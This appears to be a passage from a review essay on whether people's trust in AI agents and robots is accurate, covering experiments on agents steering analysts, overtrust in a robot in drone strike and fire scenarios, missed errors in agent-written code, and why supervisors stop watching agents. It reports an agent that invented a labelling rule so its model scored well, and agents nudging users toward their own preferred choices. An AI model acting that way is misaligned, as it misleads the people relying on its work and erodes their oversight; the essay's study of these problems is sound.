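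Agents probably push people less strongly in everyday use than in the trial, because the researchers told the agent to take a side. The analysts also worked on just one task, with artificial data, in a field that was new to them, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of such work. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. But agents have preferences even when nobody tells them to take a side. With no assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If many teams use the same agent, their reports may agree for that reason alone, and a reader could mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

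IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, adds that analysts who trusted AI less were not reliably less influenced, and neither were those with more experience, although a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference. The agent also seemed to improve the parts of the work that have right answers. Serious errors in method or code appeared in 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI and 6 per cent of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The comparison is weak, because only 11 people worked without AI and they had chosen to. If the difference is real, the analysts had good reason to follow the agent on code. They may have been wrong to follow it just as readily on choices where its skill gave them no reason to prefer its option.

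Researchers might be able to score some of these choices against each person's own values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gave participants eight everyday dilemmas and three AI advisers, all built from a profile of the participant's values. One adviser matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. Participants then chose which adviser, if any, they would consult, allow to draft a message, or allow to act for them. With such a profile, a researcher could say that someone relied badly by her own standards, even if other people would have decided differently. This works only if she had standards that applied to the decision before she received the advice. Fewer people will have such standards for how to weight farms than for a quarrel with a friend.

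### Whether calibration fits open-ended decisions

Benk and Sokol think the problem goes beyond measurement. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. She takes it, but it has no trees to shelter her, and she slips in the rain and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was well placed, but that is little evidence that she decided well. She might have done better to wait for the fog to lift, turn back or call a more experienced hiker.

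Benk and Sokol draw on a distinction between small worlds and large worlds. In a small world, people know the options, the possible outcomes and what they want, and can at least in principle learn the probabilities. The workshop worker's choice to rely on the robot is like this. In a large world, some of these things are unknown or cannot be known. Leonard Savage, whose work underlies the standard theory of rational choice, thought it "ridiculous" to apply that theory to large worlds. Benk and Sokol argue that calibrated trust applies to small worlds, because it requires a right answer to compare the AI's output with. It also requires that answer to stay the same, but an AI system may change what its user wants while advising her. Relying on AI is also only one way of dealing with uncertainty. People also follow rules, take small, reversible steps, or stick to routines, and a researcher who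 asks only whether someone accepted the advice will miss these.

Some researchers reply, reasonably, that calibration needs a more precise definition, not a replacement. Guo and colleagues (2024) define reliance using statistical decision theory. They state what each outcome is worth, work out what a perfectly rational person would do with the available information, and compare real people with that benchmark. This deals with the problem of hindsight, because a worker who trusts a robot that succeeds 98 per cent of the time has decided well even when it drops the part. Hullman and colleagues (2025) add that many experiments don't specify the decision fully enough to have such a benchmark, so they can describe what people did but cannot show that they decided badly.

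Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once someone has settled what the decision is about, which is often the hardest part. They would judge people by how well they framed the decision and whether they chose a suitable way to make it. But a judgement about framing can also be wrong, and is harder to check than a diagnosis. Benk and Sokol admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success, however carefully she made it. Hullman's point also applies to the Greenfields trial, which shows that the agent changed the analysts' choices but doesn't show that it made them worse.

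The hiker is a weaker example than Benk and Sokol suppose, because the tool was reliable about distance and she needed to know about shelter. Someone whose trust has high functional specificity would have relied on the tool for distance and looked elsewhere for information about shelter. Benk and Sokol's argument is much stronger when nobody has settled the goal, as with the Greenfields board, which never said what it meant by productivity. A board worried about costs and a board worried about output would want different measures, so nobody could tell from a later harvest that an analyst had picked the wrong one. The analyst could safely leave most of the code to the agent, but she would need to ask the board what it wanted to know.

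## How accurately people predict machines

The analysts in the Greenfields trial were making choices with no right answer. People should find a machine easier to predict when its successes and failures are clear. The view that trust is a forecast depends on this, because there is little use in advising people to predict a machine accurately if they can't.

Researchers can measure the accuracy of people's predictions directly by asking them what a machine will do and comparing their answers with what it does. The experiment with the robot Pepper did this, and participants were right about what the robot could see 66 per cent of the time. Most researchers instead infer people's expectations from whether they follow a machine or hand it a job, but a person may also follow a robot because she is frightened, short of time or trying to be a helpful participant.

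### Following a robot out of a fire

In 2016 Robinette and colleagues staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had just made mistakes. The robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", first led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them it made mistakes on the way, such as entering the wrong room and driving in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had used to enter. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it make mistakes minutes earlier.

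If these people expected the robot to lead them to safety, they were predicting its action, and half of them had just seen evidence against that prediction. But they had other reasons to follow it. The corridor was smoky, they had little time to think, and Robinette and colleagues suggest that they may have come to see the robot as an authority figure. The robot's earlier mistakes were also weaker evidence than they seem, since a robot that can't find a meeting room may still have a correct evacuation route in its memory. This explanation is less convincing for a small follow-up trial in which the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible way out. Most participants still did not go back to the door they had come in through.

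The participants may also have guessed that the fire was staged. However, in the group's earlier computer simulations, where nobody could have felt in danger, people stopped following robots that had made mistakes. The artificial setting therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it is unclear how much of the rest was due to expectation and how much to fear.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone, with no time limit on their decisions. In each of twelve trials, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before choosing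 whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes. It actually processed nothing and disagreed in half of the trials, regardless of whether the participant was right.

| | Students in a laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
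| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants overestimated the robot's perception, crediting it with recognising symbols that it had no means of seeing. Holbrook and colleagues inferred these expectations from participants' reversals and later ratings, rather than asking for a forecast before each trial. The online participants rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. When two observers whose mistakes are independent disagree about a question with two possible answers, the less accurate one does best to defer. Participants who deferred because they believed the robot was better at the task were therefore acting sensibly on a false belief.

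Could she have found out that it was false? Nobody told her which answers were correct, so her only clue was how often the robot disagreed. Suppose she was right 72 per cent of the time, the average in the laboratory. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would disagree with her whenever exactly one of them was wrong, which happens with probability

0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 = 0.324,

or in about four trials out of twelve. This robot disagreed in six. But a robot that guessed would produce exactly six disagreements only about twice as often as the good robot would, so even a careful participant could learn little in twelve trials. Holbrook and colleagues thought people might reasonably have noticed that the robot was faulty. That seems to ask too much of them, although they could have given it less credit to begin with.

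Obedience could also explain why people gave way to the robot. Holbrook and colleagues reply that people who rated the robot as more intelligent gave way more often, which suggests that they were deferring to its competence. The timing of the ratings weakens this evidence, because participants gave them after the task, and someone who had given way six times had a motive to rate the robot highly. A comparison between versions of the robot is better evidence. One version was a talking humanoid that told participants when it disagreed and thanked them for changing their minds. Another displayed its verdict in a text box. People gave way to the humanoid in 67.9 per cent of disagreements and to the text box in 65.1 per cent. The gap should have been much larger if people had given way mainly because of social pressure.

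The people who gave way were unsure of their first answers. Their confidence in those answers averaged about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who stood firm, and their confidence barely rose after they switched. Many may have been using the robot to break a tie. That is still a mistake when the robot is guessing and the person's hunch is better than chance, but a milder one than blind faith.

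### From one task to the next

People often have to predict how a machine will do at a job they have never seen it attempt. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) tested what people carry over from the jobs they have seen a machine do. They recruited 400 people online to work with a simulated drone. In each round, participants could let the drone choose between two locations or give up some points to steer it themselves. For the first five rounds, the drone searched for targets in different kinds of weather, and participants saw whether it succeeded.

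Each drone was either skilled or unskilled, and either took risks for a bigger reward or played safe, which made four types. A skilled drone always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded 66 per cent of the time in a thunderstorm. An unskilled one succeeded 66 per cent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. After only a few rounds, participants who believed they had worked with a robot had to pick its type from the four. Depending on the type, between 52.5 and 70 per cent chose correctly, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

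Participants found the unskilled, cautious drone hardest to identify. Because it kept to places where success was likely, it failed less often than an unskilled drone that took risks. Xie and colleagues had told half of the 400 participants that another person was steering, although the same program made the decisions. In that group, more than half of those who worked with the unskilled, cautious drone thought it was skilled. The workshop worker could make the same mistake about a robot that had only handed her screws. Its record would reflect both its skill and the difficulty of its jobs, and she would have to separate the two before giving it a pane of glass.

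Participants then moved on to two new tasks. Mapping required the same skill in bad weather but a different kind of choice, between wide coverage and accuracy. Fire-fighting required a new skill but the same choice between a safe option and a risky one. People should therefore have carried their opinion of the drone's skill mainly to mapping and their opinion of its attitude to risk mainly to fire-fighting. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings of its skill changed by an average of 0.14 for mapping and 0.17 for fire-fighting, and their ratings of its attitude to risk changed by 0.22 for mapping and 0.16 for fire-fighting. Each rating changed less for the task it should have carried over to, so people's trust had some functional specificity, but the differences are small.

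They also don't show that anyone's expectations were accurate. Xie and colleagues never showed participants how the drone did at mapping or fire-fighting, so they didn't need to give it any skill at those tasks, and there was no performance to compare with expectations. The drone did perform the search task, and in every round participants predicted which location it would choose and whether it would succeed there. But Xie and colleagues used these predictions to study why people delegate and did not report how many were correct.

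The findings count against treating trust as a single number. Participants who liked risk were more willing to delegate to a drone they thought was risk-seeking, and cautious participants were less willing. A statistical model that included skill and attitude to risk explained people's decisions better than one based on overall trust alone. Participants also reported more trust when they thought a person was steering the drone, but they delegated about equally often either way.

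Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked a similar question about language models. They showed people whether a model had answered one question correctly and asked whether it would answer another correctly. From about 19,000 such judgements across 79 kinds of task, they found that people generalise consistently enough for software to predict their judgements. The models they tested are now long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how well people predict current ones. They also found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it, and this finding does not depend on the age of the model.

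A more accurate model can be less useful if its users can't predict its mistakes. Suppose an old model can answer 50 questions out of 100, and its users know which 50. They ask it only those, and it makes no mistakes. A new model can answer 90, but the ten it gets wrong look as easy as the rest, so its users ask it all 100. If a correct answer gains one point and a mistake loses *L* points, the old model earns 50 points and the new one earns 90 − 10*L*. The new model is therefore less useful if a mistake loses more than four points. Its users could avoid losing those points by not asking it anything, but only if they knew that they couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

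### Eyes on the road

The operator of the Uber test car was looking down shortly before the crash, but *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) provides evidence that watching the road isn't enough to prevent crashes. On a test track, 106 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for half an hour. Then the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders from the system had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) from hitting the object while looking straight at it.

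Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the danger but did not understand that they had to act. The drivers expected the car to brake or steer and it did neither, so they were wrong about the last stage of the perceive, predict and act cycle. The researchers had to infer this, since they could not ask a driver for a forecast in the second before a collision. Some drivers may instead have started to respond too late. Others may have thought that a rubbish bag was not worth braking for, or that researchers would not let a volunteer have a serious crash. A test track probably makes people calmer than a public road would, but this is unlikely to explain all 21.

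On public roads, drivers sometimes neglect even the physical part of supervision. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways people's dealings with agents go wrong, includes the case of a Tesla driver who had routinely used Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, for months. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds during 37 minutes of the trip on which he died. Reminders might have made him hold the wheel more, but the test-track results suggest they might not have changed what he expected the car to do.

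Seeing an automated car fail may not lower a driver's trust in it for long. In one simulator experiment, 31 people rode in an automated car and rated their trust in it after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale but returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre, and it finished no lower than that of drivers who had seen no fault on that drive.

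If these ratings were forecasts of reliability, they recovered too fully, because drivers should expect a car with one failure in seven to be less reliable than a car with none. But every driver had already met a harmless malfunction in practice, and the later one was harmless too. Drivers may have learned that this car fails safely, in which case it was reasonable for their trust to recover.

Their loss of trust when asked to take the wheel is harder to justify, because a car that hands over control at the limit of its abilities is working as designed. The first request lowered trust only briefly. After the second, trust was still falling when the car had resumed driving, though the researchers took only one more measurement. In a follow-up with 47 people, drivers who had learned in advance why the car might malfunction, and had experienced a malfunction in practice, showed no clear drop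 in trust when one occurred. None of these drivers gave a probability that the car would cope with the next manoeuvre, so the ratings show whether trust rose or fell but not whether it was ever accurate.

### Work that looks finished

A driver finds out when the car has failed, but someone who delegates writing or programming may get a faulty result that looks just like a good one. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent and had to get the code through a set of automatic checks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained an error that made the checks fail in another two. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on unusual inputs. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only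 basic functions.

Participants missed 43 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results. After each task, they rated their confidence that the finished code met every requirement, and for 34 of those 43 failures they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident about the code they had got wrong as about the code they had corrected, so their ratings had almost no resolution. Unlike most experiments in this field, this one recorded an explicit judgement about the agent's action that could turn out true or false, specifically about what its code would do in cases the checks did not cover.

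Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more useful. Sixteen of them found one hidden error and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they found the error. So people had some idea of how hard they had looked, but they still felt confident when they had not looked hard. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that difference is the time it took to fix the error.

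Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether an obvious failure made people more careful. When a task with a hidden error came directly after one with failed checks, participants found the error in 12 of 24 cases. When they had done one task with correct code in between, they found it in 1 of 11. Any extra caution may have faded after a single correct task, but the second group had only six people. The tasks also varied a great deal in difficulty, although the difference remained after an adjustment for this. Over the whole experiment, however, people found 39 per cent of hidden errors before an obvious failure and 40 per cent after one.

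After the researchers showed participants the true results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden errors they found rose from 28 to 51 per cent, while their confidence stayed about the same. The feedback seems to have made them better at checking, but they may also just have got used to the set-up.

The experiment was harsh in that the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, probably far more often than participants were used to. Someone who relies on a good agent at work could reasonably expect short programs to be correct in a laboratory too. That expectation became harder to defend after the first obvious failure showed that this agent made mistakes.

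Ma and colleagues, in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found the same gap between confidence and quality among 20 professionals who took a data-science hiring test with the help of an agent. The test asked for a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the instructions stated that the data did not record who had left. Left to itself, the agent made up a rule that labelled people as leavers based on certain working patterns, then trained a model to predict those labels from the same patterns. The model scored around 90 per cent because it was rediscovering the agent's rule. Of the 15 participants who got as far as a trained model, eleven, including four experts, submitted one with this flaw without noticing it.

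Before the session, participants rated how much they trusted AI with such work and how comfortable they were delegating it. Those who trusted AI more were more confident in the finished product (a correlation of 0.68), but the researchers who graded their work did not find it more complete or more valid. If trust accurately predicted what a person would get from the agent, these participants should have got better results.

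Delegation had clearer effects than trust. Participants who left more to the agent finished more of the test but could explain less of it afterwards. Two designers handed in complete solutions but could not answer any of the researchers' questions about how their models worked. The paper's summary also links heavier delegation to invalid solutions, but the detailed results show no significant link. Time pressure is a plausible part of the explanation. Participants had 30 minutes for a test that real applicants had several days to complete, and someone with half an hour may delegate work she would otherwise do herself.

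People also predicted their own involvement poorly. Seven of the 12 less experienced participants were less closely involved when working with AI than they had said they usually were, and none were more involved. The unfamiliar task may explain some of this gap. The gap still matters because someone who hands over a job and plans to catch any mistakes is relying on a prediction of her own behavior as well as the agent's.

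*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on how agents are changing software engineering, describes a trial that did collect forecasts. Sixteen experienced developers predicted that AI tools would make them 20 to 24 per cent faster on projects they knew well, but they took 19 per cent longer. According to Ma and colleagues, the developers still believed they had worked about 20 per cent faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial does not measure how much time current agents save. It does show that skilled people can use a tool for many hours and still be wrong about whether it helps, perhaps because they rarely see how long the same job would have taken without it.

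### Why supervisors stop watching

Many companies and regulators deal with unpredictable agents by requiring a person to oversee them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent makes people worse at oversight. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less its operator practises the job and follows what is going on, so she is least prepared when she has to step in.

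Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways this happens with agents. An agent that keeps asking for permission trains its user to approve requests without reading them. Agents also produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them. A user who stops following the details loses track of the state of the work, and over months she may lose the skill to judge it. Someone who uses an agent from the start may never acquire that skill. Theirs is a position paper with no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from people's accounts of their own habits.

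The mechanisms also work at different speeds, which helps show how much each explains. The programmers missed 43 hidden errors within a single session, far too soon for their skills to have faded. Their initial lack of skill probably mattered more, since self-described beginners found 17 per cent of the hidden errors and advanced programmers found 57 per cent. Skill loss may well be a problem over years of use, but only a study lasting years could show it.

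Some loss of attention is also reasonable. The worker who glances up at each delivery should stop once the robot drops fewer than one part in 180. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, a regular user of AI reasoned similarly, saying that once a system was doing a good job, "I can offload this." Others checked carefully when the stakes were high and hardly at all when they were low. But one interviewee admitted that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." An observer can't tell whether someone decided to stop checking or drifted into it until the agent moves on to a riskier job, because only a person who made a decision has a reason to revisit it.

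Permission requests seem especially likely to cause drift. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) worried about permissions "quite a bit" at first, but relaxed after a while because the agent kept "asking for similar permissions." After twenty harmless requests to read a file, a user has good reason to expect the next read request to be harmless, but little evidence about a request to delete a file. If she has stopped reading the requests, she will not notice which kind she is approving.

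Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, asked 12 people who use agents every day what they do while the agent works. Ten often watched it to catch errors and eleven switched to another task, so most did both. They found it hard to settle on either because they could not predict how long a run would take. One said a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour." In a later experiment with 16 other people, half of the waits lasted less than about 75 seconds. Participants using the ordinary interface left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits, sometimes to answer messages or look at lunch menus.

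Watching the agent helped the interviewees little, so their inattention was not necessarily negligence. One did stop an agent in time after noticing that it was "looking at the wrong folder," but most described the agent's running account of its work as illegible. One who watched the screen said they still missed the end of a run "all the time." Another, who had no technical background, said "I don't know what it's doing" and added, "I basically trust it." Watching more closely would have done little for this person, who could not tell from the display what the agent was about to do next.

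## How robots make themselves predictable

People who supervise a software agent often can't tell from its display what it will do next. A robot arm is easier to follow because people can watch it move, and its designers can choose movements that make its next action clearer. Designers can also show people in advance how the robot behaves in difficult situations, display its plans while it works, or have it choose tasks based on how much its partner seems to trust it.

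### Movement that gives away the goal

Suppose a chisel and a knife lie side by side on the bench and the robot is about to fetch one of them. The worker will want to know early which one it is, so that she can reach for the other. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

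Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for each. Both start from a cost *C*, which measures how inefficient a path *ξ* looks to the observer, for instance because it is long. The predictability score is

Predictability(*ξ*) = exp(−*C*[*ξ*]),

so the cheapest path is the most predictable, and each extra unit of cost lowers the score by about 63 per cent.

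For legibility, the observer reasons from the movement to the goal. At each time *t* she has seen part of the path, and she gives each possible goal a probability. If *G*\* is the robot's actual goal,

Legibility(*ξ*) = ∫ *P*(*G*\* | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *f*(*t*) is a weight that is larger early in the movement, such as the time remaining. The score is the average probability that she gives to the right goal, with early moments counting most.

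Dragan and Srinivasa assume that she works out this probability by asking which goal the movement so far would serve efficiently. If both tools seemed equally likely at the start, then

*P*(chisel) / *P*(knife) = exp(progress towards the chisel − progress towards the knife),

where progress is the amount by which the movement has reduced the lowest possible cost of reaching that tool.

Suppose the tools lie 40 centimetres ahead of the gripper, with the chisel 10 centimetres to the right and the knife 10 centimetres to the left, and every 5 centimetres of path adds one penalty unit. The robot is fetching the chisel. It can reach straight for it, a path of 41.2 centimetres, or swing out to a point 15 centimetres to the right and then come back in, a path of 45.6 centimetres. The table shows how confident the worker should be that the robot is reaching for the chisel.

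| Distance forward | Straight reach | Reach that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cm | 58% | 72% |
| 20 cm | 71% | 91% |
| 30 cm | 88% | 95% |

If we give these four moments weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the straight reach has a legibility score of 0.60 and the swing has 0.69, but the swing's predictability score is only 42 per cent of the straight reach's. The straight reach is better for a worker who has asked for the chisel and only wants to keep her elbow out of the way. If she doesn't know which tool is coming, she can work it out sooner from the swing.

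With two goals, swinging further out always raises the legibility score a little, so a robot that simply maximised this score would move its arm further and further to the right. A worker would eventually conclude that the robot was broken or was heading for something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped how inefficient the path could be. They tested different caps with 297 people, who watched a dot move towards one of two goals and stopped the video when they knew which. Exaggeration helped up to a cap of 40 units, with no further gain beyond that. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated path, with a cap of 320, were less confident about the goal and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither.

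The cost function also has to match what the observer expects. In another experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa showed 432 people videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Viewers inferred the goal better from the legible paths, but the type of path explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in their scores. The straight path was closer to what they expected from the dot and the human, but not from HERB. When the researchers asked five other people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side, another that it would move one joint at a time, and a third that it would grasp the object from above. A path can therefore be predictable to the engineer who planned it but to hardly anyone else. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) lists later studies in which researchers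 trained models of observers instead of assuming a cost function.

Watching a video is also easier than working beside a robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. When the possible cups stood close together, participants needed 33 per cent less time to identify the right one with legible motion than with predictable motion. But they didn't complete the order significantly faster. In the recordings, some participants who had guessed early paused to look back at the robot and check their guess.

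The participants rated the legible motion at least as predictable as the straight reach, and some wrongly recalled that the straight reach had first gone towards the other cup. Sixteen other people imagined the movement before watching both versions, and about 70 per cent of the time they chose the straight reach as the one they had expected. People who find a movement easy to work with seem to come to believe that they expected it, which is a good reason to collect forecasts before the robot moves.

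Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of motion, so a robot can apparently help people anticipate it without making them trust it more. But the sample was small, and *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other research in which legible motion did increase trust and comfort.

The right amount of exaggeration also depends on the scene. If the chisel and the knife are at opposite ends of the bench, a straight reach is clear enough. Roboticists now generate such motion with diffusion models, which learn from examples to turn random noise into a path. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier model of this kind because it didn't account for how ambiguous the scene was, so someone had to set the amount of exaggeration by hand.

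Even a worker who knows that the arm is heading for the chisel may be startled when it jerks or suddenly changes route. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot move more predictably as its uncertainty grows and give clear cues about its next action. For example, a robot that lost sight of the worker's hand could slow down on its current path instead of trying a detour.

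### Moments when the choice matters

A worker can watch the robot for weeks without learning what it does when her hand is under its arm, because that rarely happens. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing people such moments in advance. They call a situation a critical state if the robot's choice of action matters a great deal.

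Their method applies to robots that have learned a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. During training, many such robots also learn an action value *Q*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the robot takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts well from then on. A situation is critical if

max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*,

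where the maximum and the average are over all available actions and *t* is a threshold that the designer chooses. The left-hand side is the amount the robot expects to lose by acting at random.

| Situation | Continue | Slow down | Stop | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm over an empty bench | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Worker's hand under the arm | −50 | −20 | 10 | 30 |

With these made-up values and a threshold of 5, only the second situation is critical. Designers can also look for situations in which the policy strongly favours a few actions. This works only if they train the robot to act as randomly as it can without losing much reward, so that it favours particular actions only where the choice makes a large difference to reward. Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable, because a policy can learn to exploit quirks of its environment to appear more random.

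The values are the robot's own estimates and may be wrong. If the robot had never learned that a hand under the arm matters, the situation would not appear among its critical states, and a worker who noticed the gap would know to keep her hand away. At any moment she considers important, she should take over unless the robot has shown her that it handles such moments properly.

People found it hard to draw conclusions from what a set of critical states left out. Huang and colleagues told 72 people about a program that plays the paddle-and-ball video game Pong. Some saw a faultless set of critical states, some saw a set in which the program made a wrong move, and some saw a set that lacked an important state. Participants who saw the wrong move trusted the program significantly less than those who saw the faultless set. Those whose set lacked a state rated the program about the same as those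 who saw the faultless set, though they were slightly more inclined to take control. Even among those who saw the faultless set, almost half said they would take over in a critical state like one they had just seen the program handle correctly.

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained one driving policy for 10,000 rounds and another for 3,000. The two crashed at similar rates in a simulator where the car could steer but not brake, once every 700 time steps for the first and once every 640 for the second. But the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could manage. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, a one-minute drive with each, or each policy's behaviour at randomly chosen moments. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more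 inclined to take control from the worse policy.

The same people were also less likely than the others to take control from either policy, which could have been a mistake with the worse policy, though it may well have been right with the better one. They also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues asked people whether they would intervene, not what they thought the car would do, so the experiment shows that people could tell the policies apart but not how accurately they could predict either. The method also requires someone who knows the task well enough to recognise a mistake, and Huang and colleagues admit that it places a considerable burden on that person.

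### Displays of plans and forecasts

The worker would not have to remember a set of examples if the robot displayed its plans while it worked. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what such a display should contain. It adapts Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together, and project what will happen next. The right-hand column of this table applies the paper's three levels to the workshop.

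| Level | Information about the agent | Workshop display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | Bringing the next part to the bench by the left-hand lane |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account | The current joint is nearly finished, and a stool blocks the right-hand lane |
| 3 | The outcome it projects, and how uncertain that is | Arrival in four seconds, with an 80 per cent chance that the worker will still be at the bench |

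The worker who stepped back into the robot's lane would have benefited most from the third level, because she thought the robot had foreseen her step. People don't always need all three levels, and when time is short, the proposed action and the projected outcome may be enough. More information also takes longer to read, so Chen and colleagues suggest integrated graphics to limit the extra work.

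They do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because people should trust an agent less if the display reveals that it is unreliable. They judge a display by whether people accept the agent's correct suggestions and override its wrong ones.

Even a simple display can make people's expectations more accurate, as the virtual blocks at the edges of the robot Pepper's view did. Chen, Barnes and colleagues summarise a series of simulated military tasks that used fuller displays. As the agents became more transparent, operators performed better and found them more trustworthy. In one experiment from this research, published by Mercado and colleagues in 2016, operators directed a group of unmanned vehicles with help from an agent that recommended plans. Its first recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions, whatever the display showed. When the display showed more levels of information,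 operators made better decisions and trusted the agent more, and they did not report a heavier workload.

The operators' better decisions are good evidence that the full display helped. Their increased trust is harder to interpret, because the agent was no more reliable with the full display than with the basic one. The increase was an improvement if they had trusted the agent too little at first, but a step towards overtrust if they had trusted it about right. In the second case, only their better choices between good and bad plans suggest that the extra trust did no harm.

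### Estimating how far a partner trusts the robot

A robot that knew what the worker already expected could better choose what to show her. It could ask her after every part, but she would soon tire of answering. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, estimate a person's trust from the robot's record of successes and failures.

They describe trust at any moment with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. The first, α, stands for good experiences with the robot, and the second, β, for bad ones. The estimate of trust is the mean of the curve,

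trust = α / (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The two amounts can differ, so the model can reflect a common finding that failures affect trust more than successes do. In one illustration, Guo and Yang use 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. Here are three rounds with those amounts, for a worker who starts at α = 80 and β = 20.

| Round | Outcome | α | β | Estimated trust |
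|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 80 | 20 | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| 1 | Robot delivers the part | 100 | 20 | 100 / 120 = 83% |
| 2 | Robot drops the part | 100 | 70 | 100 / 170 = 59% |
| 3 | Robot delivers the part | 120 | 70 | 120 / 190 = 63% |

The two successes raise her trust by three and four points, and the failure lowers it by 25. As α and β grow, each new experience changes her trust less, so it gradually settles. The formula given earlier for updating a prior is the special case in which a success and a failure each count as 1.

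The level at which her trust settles depends on how she weighs her experiences. If the robot succeeds at a rate *r*, the estimate approaches

20*r* / (20*r* + 50(1 − *r*)).

Her trust in the robot that succeeds 79 per cent of the time settles at 60 per cent. If her trust rating is also her forecast, she will underestimate the robot however long she watches it. Because her break-even rate is 75 per cent, she will give up on a robot that would save her time. If successes and failures had equal weight, her trust would settle at 79 per cent. The rule may therefore describe how people change their minds, but not necessarily how they should.

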